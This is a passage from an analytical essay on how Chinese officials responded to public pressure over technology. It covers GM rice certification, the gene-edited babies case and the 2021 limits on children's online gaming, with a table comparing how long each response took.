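Giving in was fairly easy, because the project was at an early stage and there were other possible sites. A similar protest had ended a nuclear fuel project in Jiangmen, in southern China, in July 2013. But neither protest changed national policy. China went on to build smaller reprocessing plants in the remote province of Gansu, where far fewer people live near the sites.

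### Why did genetically modified rice stall?

In August 2009 the agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two varieties of rice modified to resist insects. It called them an "important achievement", as quoted in ISAAA's *GM Rice in China Gets Biosafety Certificate* (2009). Scientists involved expected large-scale production within two or three years, according to a Reuters story that GMWatch republished as *China approves GM rice safety*. But growers needed further permits, and the ministry never approved commercial planting.

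*Chinese Green Light for GM Rice and Maize Prompts Outcry* (Jia, 2010) reported that more than a hundred intellectuals and prominent officials soon protested against the certificates. Public trust suffered again in 2012, when Greenpeace revealed that researchers had fed genetically modified rice to schoolchildren in Hunan without properly informing their parents. In a 2016 survey of about 2,000 people by Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker, 47% had a negative view of genetically modified food and 12% had a positive one.

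The leadership, by contrast, wanted the technology. Xi Jinping said in 2013 that China should be bold in researching it but cautious in introducing it, and that foreign companies shouldn't dominate the market.

The certificates expired on 17 August 2014, and the ministry gave no clear reason for letting them lapse. Dialogue Earth's *GM in China* reviews several explanations. A Greenpeace official said that public concern had played an important role. But China already grew nearly enough conventional rice, so officials may have seen little reason to provoke a dispute over genetically modified rice. The ministry renewed the certificates that December but still didn't allow planting.

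Greenpeace had an interest in making public opposition look powerful, but Zhang Qifa, who led the research on the GM rice and wanted farmers to grow it, also treated public opinion as an obstacle. According to Dialogue Earth's *Should government bypass public opposition to GM rice?*, he complained that commercialisation had stopped and said that following public opinion might not be wise. Since opponents on both sides agreed that public opinion was blocking the rice, it was probably at least part of the reason.

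In December 2023 the ministry licensed 26 companies to produce and sell modified maize and soybean seed, but not rice. China imports most of its soybeans, and trade disputes with the United States had made this dependence look more dangerous. Farm animals also eat most of the maize and soybean meal, so modifying these crops may bother consumers less than modifying the rice they eat themselves. The leadership got modified crops into the fields about fourteen years after the first certificates, starting with the crops people were least likely to object to.

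### Who forced the response to gene-edited babies?

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese ethics guidelines had prohibited this since 2003 but contained no penalties. A hospital that broke the related rules on fertility treatment faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, according to the Library of Congress (2018).

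Officials ordered an investigation within about a day and soon told He Jiankui to stop his research. The first binding rules followed in June 2019, less than seven months after his announcement. Medical Xpress' *China tightens rules on genetic research after designer-baby scandal* (2019) links the rules to the global outcry, but they covered genetic material in general, and officials had published a draft as early as 2012. The scandal may mainly have helped officials finish rules they were already drafting.

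That December a court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Chinese bioethicists quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Chinese Bioethicists* noted that he had broken regulations and ethical norms but no civil or criminal law written for such a case. They thought the court might have been trying to fill the gap, and praised it for that. Legislators closed the gap in December 2020, twenty-five months after the announcement, by making it a crime to implant edited embryos. The provision took effect on 1 March 2021 and carries sentences of up to seven years. In 2024 new guidelines barred any clinical research that makes heritable changes to human genes.

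Scientists probably mattered more than the Chinese public in this case. The day after the news broke, 122 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment and warned that it would damage the reputation of Chinese research abroad. The public seems to have been less opposed to the technology itself. In a survey Sun Yat-sen University published shortly before the announcement, most respondents supported gene editing to treat or prevent disease.

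It is harder to say whether foreign scientists mattered more than Chinese ones, because the Chinese scientists were worried partly about what foreigners would think. Foreign criticism alone doesn't reliably move Chinese officials, who spent years objecting to the American embassy's air readings. In He's case, the foreign critics were asking for something already in Chinese guidelines, and no ministry or large company needed him to continue.

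### Who wanted limits on children's gaming?

On 3 August 2021 *Economic Information Daily*, a state-run newspaper, called online games "spiritual opium" and singled out Tencent's *Honor of Kings*. Tencent's shares fell by 10%, and the company announced new restrictions on children straight away, according to DW's *Chinese gaming company limits access for minors*. On 30 August, 27 days after the article, the government allowed under-18s to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and holidays.

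The article's evidence was modest. South China Morning Post's *Chinese newspaper labels gaming ‘spiritual opium’ and calls out Tencent* reports that the article cited a survey of almost 2,000 students in grades 7 to 9, of whom 11.7% played online games every day and 26.2% played every two or three days. The Chinese newspaper softened its wording after the shares fell.

Many parents worried about gaming, and officials cited their complaints when they limited children to three hours a week in 2021. But parents had been complaining for years, and the government had already restricted children to 90 minutes on most days in 2019. The leadership's attitude to technology companies changed in 2021. The China Project's *Beijing restricts kids to three hours of gaming per week* (2021) describes the new limits as part of a wider purge of the sector. Parents' support made the rule easier to introduce,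 but the state decided when to introduce it.

A rule written in a month doesn't necessarily work. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 limits and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined, though their data didn't identify which players were children. In late 2022 an industry body with ties to the state declared gaming addiction among minors "basically" solved under later, stricter limits, a claim that suited both the companies and the regulator.

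In December 2023 the same regulator proposed limits on how much all players could spend, and Tencent and a rival lost about $80 billion in market value. The proposal disappeared from the regulator's website a month later. By then the government's priorities had changed. The economy was weak, and officials were trying to reassure investors.

### What pattern do these cases support?

The table separates the two stages of the response to air pollution. The early warnings are approximate, as in the American and European cases.

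| Case | Early warning | Public event | First official act | First binding rule | Response lag | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 data | Embassy readings, 2008 | Online campaign, Nov 2011 | Announcement, Sep 2011 | National standard, Feb 2012 | Under 4 months | Nationwide coverage in 2016 |
| Smog | Embassy readings, 2008 | Severe smog, Jan 2013 | Emergency factory closures, Jan 2013 | Action plan, Sep 2013 | 8 months | Large fall in PM2.5 |
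| Xiamen | Scientists' proposal, Mar 2007 | Text messages, May 2007 | Construction halt, 30 May 2007 | None | – | Plant moved to Gulei |
| Lianyungang | Local survey, 2010 | Protests, 6 Aug 2016 | Site work suspended, 10 Aug 2016 | None | – | Reprocessing continued elsewhere |
| Modified rice | – | Open protest by critics, 2010 | No planting permits | None | – | Other crops licensed in 2023 |
| Gene-edited babies | Ethics guidelines, 2003 | Announcement, Nov 2018 | Investigation, Nov 2018 | Rules on genetic material, Jun 2019; criminal ban, Dec 2020 | Under 7 months; 25 months | Scientist jailed in 2019 |
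| Gaming | Earlier limits, 2019 | Newspaper article, 3 Aug 2021 | Stricter limits, 30 Aug 2021 | Stricter limits, 30 Aug 2021 | 27 days | Spending limits dropped in 2024 |

Local officials gave in fastest. A mayor can halt a project without getting several ministries to agree, and crowds outside his office threaten his career more than a delayed factory does. National rules took longer, and the quicker ones built on earlier work, as the American drug law of 1962 did. Ministries had been revising the air standard since 2008, and the gaming notice tightened an existing limit.

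In both protest cases, and with delivery riders, officials made concessions while suppressing organisers. In the air-pollution case they restricted rival sources of information instead. They seem to have had no need to silence anyone over the gene-edited babies, since the main critics were scientists who wanted the government to enforce its own guidelines. Suppression was therefore linked more to crowds and independent publicity than to concessions in general.

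Later enforcement followed the leadership's priorities. Air pollution stayed near the top of the agenda for a decade, and officials had targets to meet. Gaming companies faced severe pressure while the Party was disciplining the technology industry, but much less once the Party wanted growth.

Genetically modified rice fits this pattern least well. No crowd forced a quick local concession, critics argued fairly openly for years, and the rice still didn't reach the fields even though the leaders supported the technology. It isn't an example of slow rule-making either, because growers already needed permission to plant it. Opponents therefore didn't need a new rule, and officials could satisfy the public by doing nothing.

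The leadership's priorities may still explain part of it. Leaders liked the technology in general but didn't urgently need this crop. They moved faster on soybeans when they saw a need. If China had been short of rice in 2014, public hostility might have mattered much less.

Public opposition may therefore have more power over products that still need approval than over those already in use. The freeze on new robotaxis likewise left existing ones on the road.
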